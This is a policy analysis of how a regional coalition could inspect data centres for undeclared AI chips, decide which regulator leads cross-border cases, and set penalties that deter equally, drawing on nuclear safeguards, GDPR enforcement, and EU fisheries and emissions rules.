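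The coalition could employ six permanent inspectors to plan the visits and lead the teams, and national regulators could lend technicians for a few weeks a year. Borrowing staff from private data centre companies, as ABACC borrows nuclear specialists, would be riskier because they would be inspecting their competitors. Even regulators' staff should agree not to work for an operator for, say, two years after inspecting it.

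### A visit to a data centre

Suppose a team visits a data centre in State B with 1,000 racks of 32 chips each. For a routine visit, the regional body could give notice the evening before. That leaves time to arrange escorts and safety briefings, but not to move much equipment. Some visits should come without notice. Marzo says that more than 350 of the 3,500 inspections by ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, have been unannounced.

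At the door, the inspectors show their credentials and record the time. An official from State B may join them, but they do not have to wait for one. If the operator keeps them outside for more than an hour or two, the regional body issues an emergency order and State B's police help them enter. Meanwhile, an inspector watches the loading area.

Once inside, the inspectors ask for a current list of serial numbers by rack and ask staff not to move any hardware until the count is over. The inspectors choose which racks to check only after they have the list, so the operator cannot prepare those racks in advance. The regional body should also compare the serial numbers with those from the operator's other sites. Otherwise the operator could show inspectors the same servers in two buildings a week apart.

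ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Brazil and Argentina, does inexpensive checks often and more intrusive ones less often. In 2020 its inspectors made 650 measurements that left the material intact and took 34 samples for analysis. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly scan the label on every server in the chosen racks, then watch a technician use the management software to display the serial numbers of the chips inside. Because someone could have altered the software, the inspectors would open a few servers and compare those serial numbers with the ones on the chips' circuit boards. They could also run a short standard calculation on some machines, since an old chip with a new label would finish too slowly.

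Opening a server means shutting it down, which costs the operator money. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, turning off ten racks for an hour costs $640. The operator could move customers' work to other machines first, and the team could leave these checks until the last day.

Seals are useful for chips in storage, because inspectors do not have to recount the contents of a crate if its seal is intact. In the Lingen case, intact seals showed that nobody had removed any uranium during its accidental journey to America. Seals are less practical on working racks, which technicians open for repairs. A camera at every exit large enough for a server would be more useful there. The cameras should face the doors, away from customers' screens and equipment. At one European plant, Thorstensen and Chitumbo expected monitoring equipment to help cut the IAEA's work from about 410 person-days a year to 150.

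Inspectors do not need to see customers' data or AI models. A coalition could adopt several rules from the agreement between ABACC and the IAEA. The IAEA may ask for only the minimum information it needs, must keep that information confidential, and must be willing to study sensitive designs on the premises without taking copies away. In a data centre, inspectors could leave their phones outside and use scanners that record only serial numbers. They could read the customer list in the operator's office and note only the names that the coalition's rules cover.

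An operator that rents out data centre space may have no key to a tenant's locked cage and no right to let inspectors in. The coalition should also require every rental contract to allow inspections, and every tenant to name someone who can open the cage at short notice.

Before leaving, the team gives the operator a list of discrepancies. The operator then has, say, 14 days to explain them with documents or ask for a recount. At Dounreay, for example, a second count removed most of an alarming discrepancy. If servers might disappear in the meantime, inspectors can seal them. The final report should include the operator's reply and go to the regional body and State B's regulator on the same day. If the team finds a breach, the members' rules determine which authority brings the case.

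### How many sites and racks to check

Inspectors can learn a lot from a random sample, but a small one can easily miss a few false declarations. Suppose that three of State A's 60 declared sites have filed false reports, and that an inspector who visits one will notice. If the team visits 12 sites at random, the chance that it misses all three is

(48 × 47 × 46) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.505.

The first fraction, 48/60, is the chance that the team misses the first site with a false report, since it leaves 48 of the 60 sites unvisited. The other two are the chances that it also misses the second and third, given that it missed the earlier ones. The team therefore has a 49% chance of finding at least one false report, and would need 38 visits to raise that to 95%. If the same three sites kept filing false reports and the team drew a new sample of 12 each year, the chance would reach 74% after two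 years and 87% after three.

State A's proposed schedule covers all 20 sites with more than 760 chips but only four of the 40 smaller ones each year. If three of the 40 had filed false reports, the team would have a 28% chance of finding at least one in a year. That may be acceptable because the small sites average 200 chips each, but it would be less acceptable if one company owned several of them.

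The same method works inside the building. If 20 of the 1,000 racks do not match the declaration, the chance of missing all of them in a sample of *n* racks is

C(980, *n*) ÷ C(1,000, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Inspectors need to check about 140 racks for this to fall below 5%. At five minutes a rack, two pairs of inspectors could do that in about six hours. Checking all 1,000 would take them just over five eight-hour days.

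The number of racks inspectors must check depends much more on the share of false racks than on the total number of racks. If 100 of 5,000 racks were false, inspectors would need to check about 146. If only two of 1,000 were false, they would need to check nearly 780. For most purposes they could ignore two false racks, which hold only 64 chips.

Neither method can find an undeclared site, however large the sample, because inspectors choose from a list of declared sites. They could visit all 60 of State A's declared sites, count every rack correctly, and still miss a 61st building with 7,000 hidden chips. They might find a clue during a visit, such as a delivery note with another address.

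Inspectors need a list of addresses that might include the hidden sites. Suppose they use power records to identify 30 suspicious addresses, and seven of them contain the missing chips. If they visited five at random, they would have a 76% chance of finding at least one of the seven.

### Routine and challenge inspections

The team needs a different kind of authority to enter undeclared buildings. A routine inspection covers a declared site and does not imply suspicion of the operator. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice because someone suspects a breach, and it can cover an undeclared building. ABACC makes a similar distinction. According to NTI, ABACC's routine inspections compare records with the material at a plant, while its special inspections give inspectors access to additional information or places.

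The state or regional official requesting a challenge inspection should give the address, the suspected breach and the evidence. The visit could then go ahead within 24 hours unless all three members other than the host voted to stop it. Similarly, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention proceeds unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Requiring a vote to approve each visit would give the host more time to lobby its neighbours and move the chips.

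Many of these visits would be short. If a suspicious building turned out to be a cold-storage warehouse, inspectors would probably know within minutes, because a thousand working AI chips need a lot of cabling and cooling. The owner could cover unrelated equipment or keep a room closed, but would have to show some other way that no chips were there, such as with a reading from the room's power meter.

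The warehouse's owner may never have agreed to any rules about compute. Each member would therefore need a national law that allowed such searches, probably with a judge available to approve them at short notice.

A government might also request inspections to learn about a competitor or embarrass a neighbour. The coalition could limit each member to two requests a year and tell the requesting state only whether inspectors found undeclared chips. The regional body would keep details of the building and its customers confidential. The limit should not apply to the regional body's own requests, since it might need several visits to explain a large gap.

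### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Chips are easier to count than much of the material that nuclear inspectors deal with, because each chip is a separate object with a serial number. At Dounreay, inspectors had to estimate the uranium in slag, swabs and sweepings, and those measurements caused part of the discrepancy. Training a powerful model also takes hundreds or thousands of chips, so the coalition can tolerate small errors more easily than nuclear inspectors can. ABACC monitors 4,780 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly enough that inspectors cannot rule out someone making a bomb from it.

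But the coalition would have to track many more items, and they are easier to hide. State A alone has declared 100,000 chips, and a lorry can carry thousands. The American plant found the uranium from Lingen because it was radioactive. A chip that is switched off emits nothing comparable, so a crate of H100s labelled "empty" would pass the same check.

Counting chips would also miss an operator that rents them to a forbidden customer, so the coalition would still have to check billing records.

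Commercial secrecy is a familiar problem in nuclear inspections, and Brazil worried about industrial espionage when it negotiated its safeguards. A data centre holds the secrets of many customers as well as those of its operator, and some of those customers compete with companies in the inspectors' own countries. A leak could drive customers to another region, which would cost the operator far more than turning off a few racks.

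The coalition would also have to update its rules much faster. The EU replaced its 2005 safeguards regulation only in 2025, after an evaluation found that new technology had gradually made it less effective. The last revision took about a year and a half from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, and chipmakers may introduce a new generation of chips in that time. The treaty should therefore leave chip models and inspection methods to a technical annex that members can revise every year.

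Inspectors also need a rule for retired chips. Under the agreement with ABACC, safeguards on nuclear material end once it has been used up, diluted enough or made practically impossible to recover. A chip that one company retires may still work for another, so State A's 2,000 retired chips should stay on the register until an inspector has seen them destroyed or a new owner has declared them.

ABACC's political conditions may be the hardest to reproduce. Its directors told Dunlap that the agency depended on compatible technical systems, mutual confidence and a willingness to accept strict inspections. They also noted that many more countries have joined nuclear-weapon-free zones, where members promise not to develop or host nuclear weapons, than have accepted a regional inspectorate. Dunlap counts 114 countries in such zones, including those of Southeast Asia, while ABACC has two members.

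## Deciding which authority leads a case

Suppose the inspectors find State A's 7,000 missing chips running in an undeclared building. The company that owns them has its headquarters in State B and rents them remotely to customers in State C. State A's regulator can investigate because the chips are on its territory, State B's because it supervises the company, and State C's because its residents may have bought computing power that the coalition forbids.

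The company could therefore face three investigations and three fines for what it regards as one mistake. It could also face none, if State A's regulator assumes that State B knows the company best, State B's thinks State A is responsible for the building, and State C's has no experience with chips.

The EU has tried three ways of handling cases that involve more than one national authority. One authority can lead while the others keep a right to object. A central body can take over responsibility for the largest companies. Or several authorities can act at once, under a rule against punishing anyone twice for the same thing.

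### One national authority leads

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives each cross-border case a lead authority. This is normally the data protection regulator of the country where the company has its main European office. The procedure has five steps:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned.
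2. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft overlooks a breach. Silence counts as agreement.
3. The lead authority can accept an objection and circulate a new draft, which the others have two weeks to oppose. If it rejects the objection, it refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit.
4. The Board has one month, or two in a complex case, to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and its chair breaks a tie.
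5. The lead authority issues the final decision within a month and must follow the Board on the disputed points.

A regulator that cannot wait may take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

The WhatsApp case of 2021 went through all five steps. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry on 10 December 2018, according to its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*. It examined whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it passed to other Facebook companies. The Irish regulator circulated a draft decision in December 2020, and eight other regulators objected. According to BIIA, a business information association, they considered the proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million too low for the seriousness of the breach and the number of people affected. On 28 July 2021 the Board told the Irish regulator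 to reassess and increase the fine. The final fine was €225 million.

The objections clearly mattered. WhatsApp had set aside only €77.5 million the previous November, BNN Bloomberg reported, so it had apparently expected a fine much closer to the draft. This is good evidence that other members of a compute coalition can correct a lead authority that is too lenient about penalties. It is weaker evidence that they can correct a poor investigation, because the objectors had to rely mainly on what the Irish regulator had collected.

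The case took almost 33 months, and delay is the usual complaint about the whole system. The law firm Matheson notes criticism of slow complaint handling and of procedures that differ between member states. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its regulator became a bottleneck. The regulator had at least 28 privacy investigations open at the time, according to BNN Bloomberg.

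The Irish regulator has generally replied that large inquiries are complicated, and that Irish law requires it to give companies a fair hearing or risk losing in court. Disputes among regulators also take time. The WhatsApp dates only partly support this defence. The Irish inquiry and draft took two years, three-quarters of the total time, and the other regulators could not formally object until that stage was over. The argument with those regulators, the Board's decision and the final revision together took about eight months.

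The litigation has lasted even longer. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision in the EU courts, and the General Court ruled in 2022 that the company could challenge only the Irish regulator's decision, and only in an Irish court. In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, because the Board's decision had bound the Irish regulator and left it no discretion. The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the rules, more than seven years after the inquiry began. A coalition whose board can bind national regulators should expect companies to sue the board, and its treaty should name the court that will hear those cases.

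The EU has since passed a regulation on procedure in cross-border cases, which will apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) requires the lead authority to share relevant information and a summary of the key issues. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* adds that regulators will be able to use a common electronic file when they object to a draft. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce that draft, and up to 12 more in complicated cases.

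Those deadlines are generous. Counted from the start of the WhatsApp inquiry, the 15-month deadline would have fallen in March 2020, nine months before the draft appeared. But the full extension would have given the regulator until March 2021, making the draft three months early. The summary of key issues may do more good, since it lets other regulators object that an investigation is too narrow before the lead authority has spent two years on it.

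If the coalition copied the GDPR, State B would lead the case of the 7,000 chips because the company has its headquarters there. That would be a poor choice because State B has the most investment to lose and the evidence is in State A. Companies can also choose where to put a head office, so a lenient regulator would attract them. The coalition could instead give the lead to the state where most of the chips are. Location is a better test for chips than for personal data, because chips are in one place at a time and someone has to go there to seal them.

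It would also need much shorter deadlines. In the 33 months that the WhatsApp case took, 7,000 chips could complete about 24 training runs of 10^25 operations each. State A should therefore be able to seal the racks on the first day, whichever authority leads. The draft could be due within 90 days and objections within 14 days.

With only four members, a two-thirds majority means three votes, so a lead authority and one sympathetic neighbour could protect a weak draft. The GDPR's fallback vote would then end in a tie, and the chair would decide. It would be simpler to bar the lead authority from voting on objections to its own draft, so that two of the other three could overrule it.

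### The centre takes the largest companies

The EU chose central enforcement for the most capable AI models instead of relying on a lead country. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call this choice wise in *Global AI Governance*. They point out that regulators long under-enforced the GDPR against large technology companies, and that central enforcement reduces the need for every member state to recruit scarce specialists.

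Under the AI Act, the European Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, also gives the Office exclusive responsibility for many AI systems. In the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), these are systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. They also supervise some systems built on a model from the same company or group, such as AI in certain regulated products and systems that police forces provide. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model therefore usually answers to a national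 authority.

The law also covers cases that no authority wants to take. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. A coalition should copy the duty to give reasons but set a much shorter deadline.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission says it can request information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101*. It has five years to impose a fine, and if the breach is continuing, that period starts on the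 day the breach stops. But the Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked them about access for outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

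These were requests for information, so they show that a central office can contact dozens of companies on three continents within weeks of getting its powers, but not yet that it can win a contested case.

National enforcement has been harder to organise. In *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that member states were struggling to coordinate regulators with different structures, approaches and resources. Officials hoped a single contact point in each country and stronger coordination by the EU would help, but expected no quick solution. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement will depend on member states designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.

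A central office can be understaffed too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

From 2028, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority will directly supervise about 40 banks and other financial companies that operate in at least six member states and carry a high risk of money laundering. National supervisors will remain responsible for the rest. Each of the 40 will have a joint supervisory team of Authority staff and supervisors from the countries concerned. An Authority official will coordinate the team, and the Authority will make the binding decisions.

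National supervisors on such a team contribute knowledge of the company, the language and the local law, but cannot let the company off on their own. The Authority has not yet supervised anyone directly, so its results are unknown. But the European Central Bank has used similar teams for the euro area's largest banks since 2014, which suggests the arrangement is at least workable.

For compute, the regional body could lead cases against any company with more than 5,000 chips, or with chips in more than one member state. But it would not know about a company that had declared no chips. When the gap in State A first appears, nobody knows whether one company owns all 7,000 chips or seven companies own 1,000 each.

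The coalition should therefore assign cases by the size of the suspected breach as well as the size of the company. The regional body could open every case in which more than 3,000 chips remained unexplained, the same threshold that triggers an inspection. If the owner was small and local, the regional body would pass the case to State A. Otherwise it would form a team of two of its own investigators and one official from each of States A, B and C. State B's official could explain the company's accounts but could not stop the case.

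This would take few staff. If two regional investigators spent six months on each case, a team of four could handle four cases a year. The investigators should not be the people who carried out the inspection, and a separate panel should decide on the penalty, so that nobody judges their own work.

### Several authorities act at once

The three states could also each open a case under their own laws, so that none has to wait for a slow lead authority. Some parallel cases will happen anyway. For example, State A's customs office may already be investigating how the chips entered the country, and it will not drop that investigation when a compute regulator gets involved.

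The main legal limit on parallel cases is *ne bis in idem*, the rule that no one may be tried or punished twice for the same act. In the EU, Article 50 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights contains this rule, which applies across member states' borders. It covers administrative fines that are punitive or severe enough to count as criminal in nature. A final acquittal triggers the rule just as a conviction does. The Digital Omnibus restates the rule for AI, requiring member states to respect it where the same conduct breaks both the Omnibus's new bans on sexual imagery and criminal law.

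On 22 March 2022 the EU's Court of Justice decided two cases that show how far the rule goes. The first, *bpost*, concerned two Belgian authorities enforcing different laws. The postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million for a discount scheme that it considered discriminatory. Before a Belgian court annulled that fine, the competition authority fined bpost about €37.4 million over the same scheme, for abusing its dominant position.

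The Court of Justice held that a second case on the same facts can be lawful under strict conditions. The two laws must have different legitimate aims, and the rules must be clear enough for the company to foresee that both might apply. The authorities must coordinate and act close together in time. The combined penalties must fit the seriousness of what the company did.

*Nordzucker* concerned two countries enforcing the same law. Germany's competition authority had punished a sugar cartel, and its decision mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria's authority then brought a case that relied on the same call. The Court of Justice held that Austria could proceed only if the final German decision had not already punished the cartel for its effects in Austria. Mentioning the call was not enough to block the second case. But if the German decision had punished the cartel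 for those effects, the exception in *bpost* would not allow the second case, because both authorities were enforcing the same ban for the same purpose.

The two judgments allow more than one case over the 7,000 chips, but not three identical ones. If State A fines the company for failing to declare them, State B cannot fine it again under the same coalition rule for the same failure. State C could still bring a case over forbidden rentals, because they are a different act. State A's customs office could punish smuggling if that was also a separate act. If the office relied on the same facts as the compute regulator, it would have to meet the conditions in *bpost*.

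Suppose the company had also hidden 2,000 chips in State B. If State A's decision punished it for all 9,000, State B could do nothing about its own 2,000. State A should therefore list the serial numbers that its decision covers. A greater worry is that State B could move first, impose a token fine for all 9,000 chips, and so protect the company from a serious penalty in State A. To prevent this, the coalition should bar members from issuing a final decision until the others have seen the draft.

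The rule would not stop State A from sealing the chips or ordering the company to declare them, since those measures are not punishments.

Outside Europe, a coalition could not assume that even this protection would apply. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains a similar rule, but it applies only within a single state. Three Southeast Asian governments could therefore each punish the same company for the same chips unless their own laws or a treaty prevented it. Companies would have good reason to ask for such a treaty provision, and governments would have good reason to grant it, because it would also make host states less risky for honest operators.

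The regional body looks like the best lead for this case. State B has a conflict of interest, State A cannot easily get documents from a head office in another country, and three parallel cases would mostly lead to arguments about which came first. Smaller cases that involve only one state can stay with that state's regulator. Customs offices and prosecutors can bring their own cases if they tell the lead authority first.

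### What the inspectors hand over

The investigators and the panel that decides the case will not have seen the building, so they depend on the inspectors' file. The Digital Omnibus gives a minimum for cases that national authorities refer to the AI Office: the company's name, the facts, the rules it may have broken, and the reasons for suspecting it. A file about chips needs more:

- the owner of the chips, the landlord and the customers, with the documents that identify them
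- the time, address and legal basis of the visit, and the inspectors' names
- serial numbers, photographs, and a log of everyone who handled a sealed server
- the calculation of State A's gap, with the suppliers' and customs records behind it
- the company's reply, and any evidence that supports it
- a list of documents that contain trade secrets, with a redacted copy of each

The treaty should state that the lead authority may use this material in a penalty case, although a national court might not accept it. The treaty should also limit other uses. The Digital Omnibus allows the AI Office to use what it collects in its investigations only to enforce the AI Act. A similar limit would reassure an operator that its customer list will not reach a competitor's government.

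The company must be able to see the evidence against it so that it can answer the accusation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out this process for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The provider can see redacted versions of every document that the findings mention. Normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the full file, and they may not show it to the provider. Restricting access in this way would suit a chip case well, because the suppliers' records would reveal how many chips the company's rivals had bought.

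The coalition also has to decide how strong the evidence must be. The same level would not make sense at every stage, since inspectors can't be expected to prove a breach before they have entered the building. For the chips in State A, the levels could be:

| Step | Evidence needed | In State A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Written query | A gap above the agreed limit | 7,000 chips missing from the balance |
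| Challenge inspection | Reasonable suspicion about a particular place | A large unexplained gap and a power record for the building |
| Sealing the chips | Evidence of a breach at first sight | Chips on the racks and no matching declaration |
| Fine | Clear and convincing evidence against a particular company | Serial numbers, proof of ownership and no good explanation |

Similarly, the Commission can order urgent measures against a model provider before the full case on a "prima facie" finding, meaning the evidence shows a breach unless the provider can rebut it.

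The gap alone should never be enough for a fine, because it does not identify anyone. Even if power records narrow the search to 30 addresses, seven of which hold the chips, the chance that any given address holds them is only 23%. That may justify visiting an address, but not fining its owner.

"Clear and convincing" is a standard of proof between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt", the usual standard in criminal trials. Under the lower standard, an authority could impose a very large fine when it was only 51% sure of a breach. Under the higher one, a company might avoid a penalty by keeping poor records. All four members should use the same standard. Otherwise the choice of lead authority could decide the result, and companies and governments would fight over that choice instead of the evidence.

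The inspectors should also record anything that bears on intent or negligence. A university that forgot 200 chips in a storeroom may have been careless, and a warning might be enough. A company that bought 7,000 chips and pays for their electricity will find it much harder to argue that it forgot to report them.

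## Setting penalties that deter equally

Once the lead authority has proved who hid the chips, it has to choose a penalty. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention fining data centres and seizing illicit chips, but don't suggest amounts. If a coalition aligns penalties by setting the same fine in every member state, that fine may deter companies in one state and not in another.

### The basic condition

A company that treats cheating as a business decision compares what it would gain with what it expects to lose. A penalty deters it if

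chance of punishment × penalty > gain from cheating.

The operator in State B declared 10,000 chips but holds 12,000. Suppose it gains €20 million a year by renting the hidden 2,000 to forbidden customers. That is €10,000 a chip, which is plausible because a chip that rents for $2 an hour brings in about $17,500 a year before costs. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the fine must exceed €80 million to outweigh the gain on average.

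Suppose States A, C and D would fine the company €90 million, but State B's law caps fines at €10 million. The cap reduces the expected loss in State B to €2.5 million, so State B deters only violations that would gain the company less than that. On average, the company would lose €2.5 million by hiding its chips in State A but make €17.5 million by hiding them in State B. Companies would therefore move their cheating to State B unless moving cost more than they stood to gain.

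The calculation assumes that the company keeps its gain even if it is caught. If the authority also confiscates the €20 million, a fine of just over €60 million is enough. If the gain is not confiscated, but appeals postpone payment by three years and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, the fine must rise to about €106 million.

The company must also be able to pay. A subsidiary with €15 million in assets can't lose more than that, however large the fine, so a one-in-four chance of punishment will not deter it from a gain above €3.75 million. The coalition could reduce this problem by making the parent company liable too.

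Companies can only guess their chance of punishment, and the people who decide to cheat may not bear the loss. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may care little about a fine that arrives after he leaves. Fines deter least when money is not the main aim. A developer that expects its hidden chips to produce the world's most powerful model might accept almost any fine, as might a government that supports it.

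### Why equal fines deter unequally

Suppose all four states adopt the €80 million fine but differ in how often they catch and punish cheating:

| State | Chance of punishment | Largest gain that €80 million deters | Fine needed to deter a €20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | €40 million | €40 million |
| B | 25% | €20 million | €80 million |
| C | 20% | €16 million | €100 million |
| D | 10% | €8 million | €200 million |

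These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI chips. But the chances of being caught would differ even within one state, since State A's inspectors would visit only a tenth of its small sites each year.

Where detection is worse, shared inspectors are a better remedy than higher fines because they would bring the states' chances of detecting a breach closer together. If the coalition raised fines instead, State D would have to fine a company five times as much as State A for the same breach because State D's regulator was weak. Companies would reasonably object to that.

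Company size matters to the choice of fine mainly because large companies can hide more chips and small ones may be unable to pay. The AI Act bases its largest fines on turnover because a fine of €10 million is trivial to a company with €10 billion in revenue. But 2,000 hidden chips bring in roughly the same money whoever owns them, so a fine based only on turnover would be excessive for a large company that hid 50 chips and far too small for a new company that hid 5,000.

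### Unequal fines in EU fisheries

The EU has tried for years to align penalties for illegal fishing. It sets common fishing rules, but national authorities inspect the boats and punish offenders. EU lawmakers worried that illegal operators would choose to fish in the waters of the most lenient states.

The European Court of Auditors, in *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (2022), found that this alignment had largely failed. The average fine for a similar offence ranged from about €200 in Cyprus, Lithuania and Estonia to more than €7,000 in Spain. The maximum administrative fine ranged from €1,624 in Romania to €600,000 in Spain. The figures come from a European Commission study of national penalties from 2015 to 2019.

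The maximum fines set by law were a poor guide to what offenders paid. Estonia had the highest maximum criminal fine, €16 million, yet one of the lowest average fines. Spain had the highest average fine but often gave only warnings, even for serious offences. States also differed in which offences they classed as serious and in how often they confiscated fish or illegal gear.

National authorities were much better at following up the serious offences they detected. They investigated or prosecuted 92% of them, and 92% of all the cases they pursued ended in a sanction, so roughly 85% of detected serious offences probably led to a penalty, on average within ten months. The main weakness was that penalties in some states did not match what offenders had gained.

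The audit is strong evidence that requiring states to impose "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties does not produce similar fines. It is weaker evidence that boats move to lenient states, because its figures compare penalties and do not show where boats chose to fish.

### Minimum fines and penalty points

*Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (2023) sets minimum levels for fines across the European Union. For a serious offence that yields fish, national law must set a minimum fine of at least the value of the fish and a maximum fine of at least five times that value. For a repeat offence within three years, the multiples rise to two and eight. States can use standard rates based on average catches, or criminal penalties with an equivalent effect.

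A common minimum penalty is a good model for compute because stricter states can still set higher ones. If State B's lowest fine already deters cheating, it doesn't matter that State A's is higher.

But the EU's minimum is too low to deter on its own. If the gain equals the value of the fish, a fine of the same amount deters only an offender who is certain to be punished. A fine of five times the value deters when the chance of punishment exceeds 20%. If the authorities also confiscate the catch, the required chance falls to 50% for the smaller fine and about 17% for the larger one. The real gain is somewhat smaller because catching fish costs money.

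National authorities may also set penalties below the minimum when there are mitigating circumstances. This is sensible in individual cases, but a lenient state could do it routinely. A compute coalition could require each regulator to send the regional body written reasons for every penalty below the minimum.

The regulation also revised a system of penalty points, similar to the one many countries use for driving licences. A licence holder receives three points for failing to report catches accurately, five for falsifying documents and seven for obstructing an inspector. At 18 points, the state suspends the fishing licence for at least two months. Further suspensions last four months at 36 points, eight at 54 and a year at 72. At 90 points the holder loses the licence permanently.

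The vessel's master receives the same points, which gives the person in command at sea a reason to obey the rules. Anyone who buys the vessel takes on its points. If the holder goes three years without another serious offence, the authorities delete all the points. Offenders can also lose access to EU fisheries funding, according to the European Commission.

Suspensions adjust to a company's size without anyone calculating its turnover, because two months in port costs a large trawler more than a small boat. But points accumulate slowly. A skipper who only misreports catches is first suspended after six confirmed offences. If the authorities confirmed one in four offences, he could misreport about 24 times before losing two months' fishing.

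The points system also works only if states use it. The auditors found that Greece, Romania, Croatia and Ireland had rarely or never given points for serious offences under the earlier rules.

The new minimum fines have applied only since 10 January 2026, so their effect is still unknown. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which covers 2020 to 2024, records a rise in serious offences from about 1,445 in the first year to 1,979 in the last. This could reflect more cheating or better detection. Only about one in eight suspected offences of all kinds was confirmed. A compute coalition should therefore calculate the chance of punishment from confirmed cases. If inspectors find half of all hidden chips but only half of those cases succeed, the chance of punishment is 25%.

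### A fixed price per chip

The EU's emissions trading system has a much simpler penalty. The system covers all 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as well as electricity generation in Northern Ireland, according to Carbon Brief. Companies must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. The emissions trading directive sets a penalty of €100 for each tonne without an allowance (European Union, 2024). For allowances issued since 2013, the penalty rises with consumer prices.

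Such a price is easy to align because every regulator multiplies the shortfall by the same number. This leaves regulators little room to be lenient and lets companies work out the bill in advance. A company that pays must still hand over the missing allowances the following year. States also publish the names of companies that fall short.

The EU's penalty for companies that hand over too few emissions allowances works well partly because a shortfall is easy to detect. Independent verifiers check each company's emissions, and officials subtract the allowances it has handed over. Because detection is nearly certain, a penalty of €100 a tonne can be enough to deter companies. Other breaches, including false emissions reports, come under national penalties. Hiding chips is more like filing a false report than handing over too few allowances, so the EU has no common penalty for the kind of breach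 that a compute coalition faces.

The coalition could still set a price per undeclared chip, but it would have to allow for a lower chance of detection. If hiding a chip gains the operator €10,000 a year and the chance of punishment is one in four, the price must exceed €40,000. At €40,000 each, the State B operator's 2,000 chips come to €80 million, as before. But State B's €10 million cap would cover only the first 250 chips, so the company could hide the other 1,750 without increasing its fine.

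The penalty should apply for each year of concealment, because a hidden chip keeps earning money. If the starting date is unclear, the authority could count from the chip's delivery unless the owner shows that concealment began later. Setting the penalty per H100-equivalent would account for newer, faster chips. Members should also review the amount every year against chip rents, which can change quickly and which consumer prices track poorly.

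A fine based on rental income would not deter everyone. The company with 7,000 hidden chips in State A would owe €280 million for a year. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, it would pay €70 million on average, so it would still cheat if it expected to earn €1 billion from a forbidden model. The coalition would need other penalties for such cases.

### Seizure, exclusion and loss of exports

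The alternatives to a fine would affect the operator in State B in different ways. Suppose a new chip costs €30,000. The operator earns €3,000 a year from each of its 10,000 declared chips and expects to earn the same from each of the 5,000 more it plans to buy.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Loss to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of €40,000 a chip | Lead authority | €80 million |
| Seizure of the 2,000 hidden chips | Authorities where the chips are | €60 million |
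| Two-year exclusion from the coalition's market | All members | €60 million |
| Two years without new chips | Exporting government | €30 million |

**Seizure** works even if the company has no money and, unlike a fine, prevents further use of the chips. It is therefore the best penalty for a developer that cares more about its model than about money. But the company loses less as the chips age, and they may belong to a lender or leasing company that knew nothing about the breach. The coalition could return chips to an innocent owner that declares them and proves that the offender no longer controls them.

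**Exclusion from the market** most hurts companies that want to stay in the region. It also hurts their customers, who would need perhaps 60 days to move their work elsewhere. The €60 million figure holds only if the operator cannot use its declared chips outside the coalition. If it can ship them to another country and find new customers there, it loses much less.

Exclusion also fails if one member ignores it, so a coalition could copy the EU's emissions rules for shipping. If a company has not handed over enough allowances for at least two reporting periods in a row and other measures have failed, one port state can issue an expulsion order. The other member states must then refuse entry to the company's ships, or detain those that fly their own flag. Similarly, an order from State A could stop the operator from running chips in States B, C and D.

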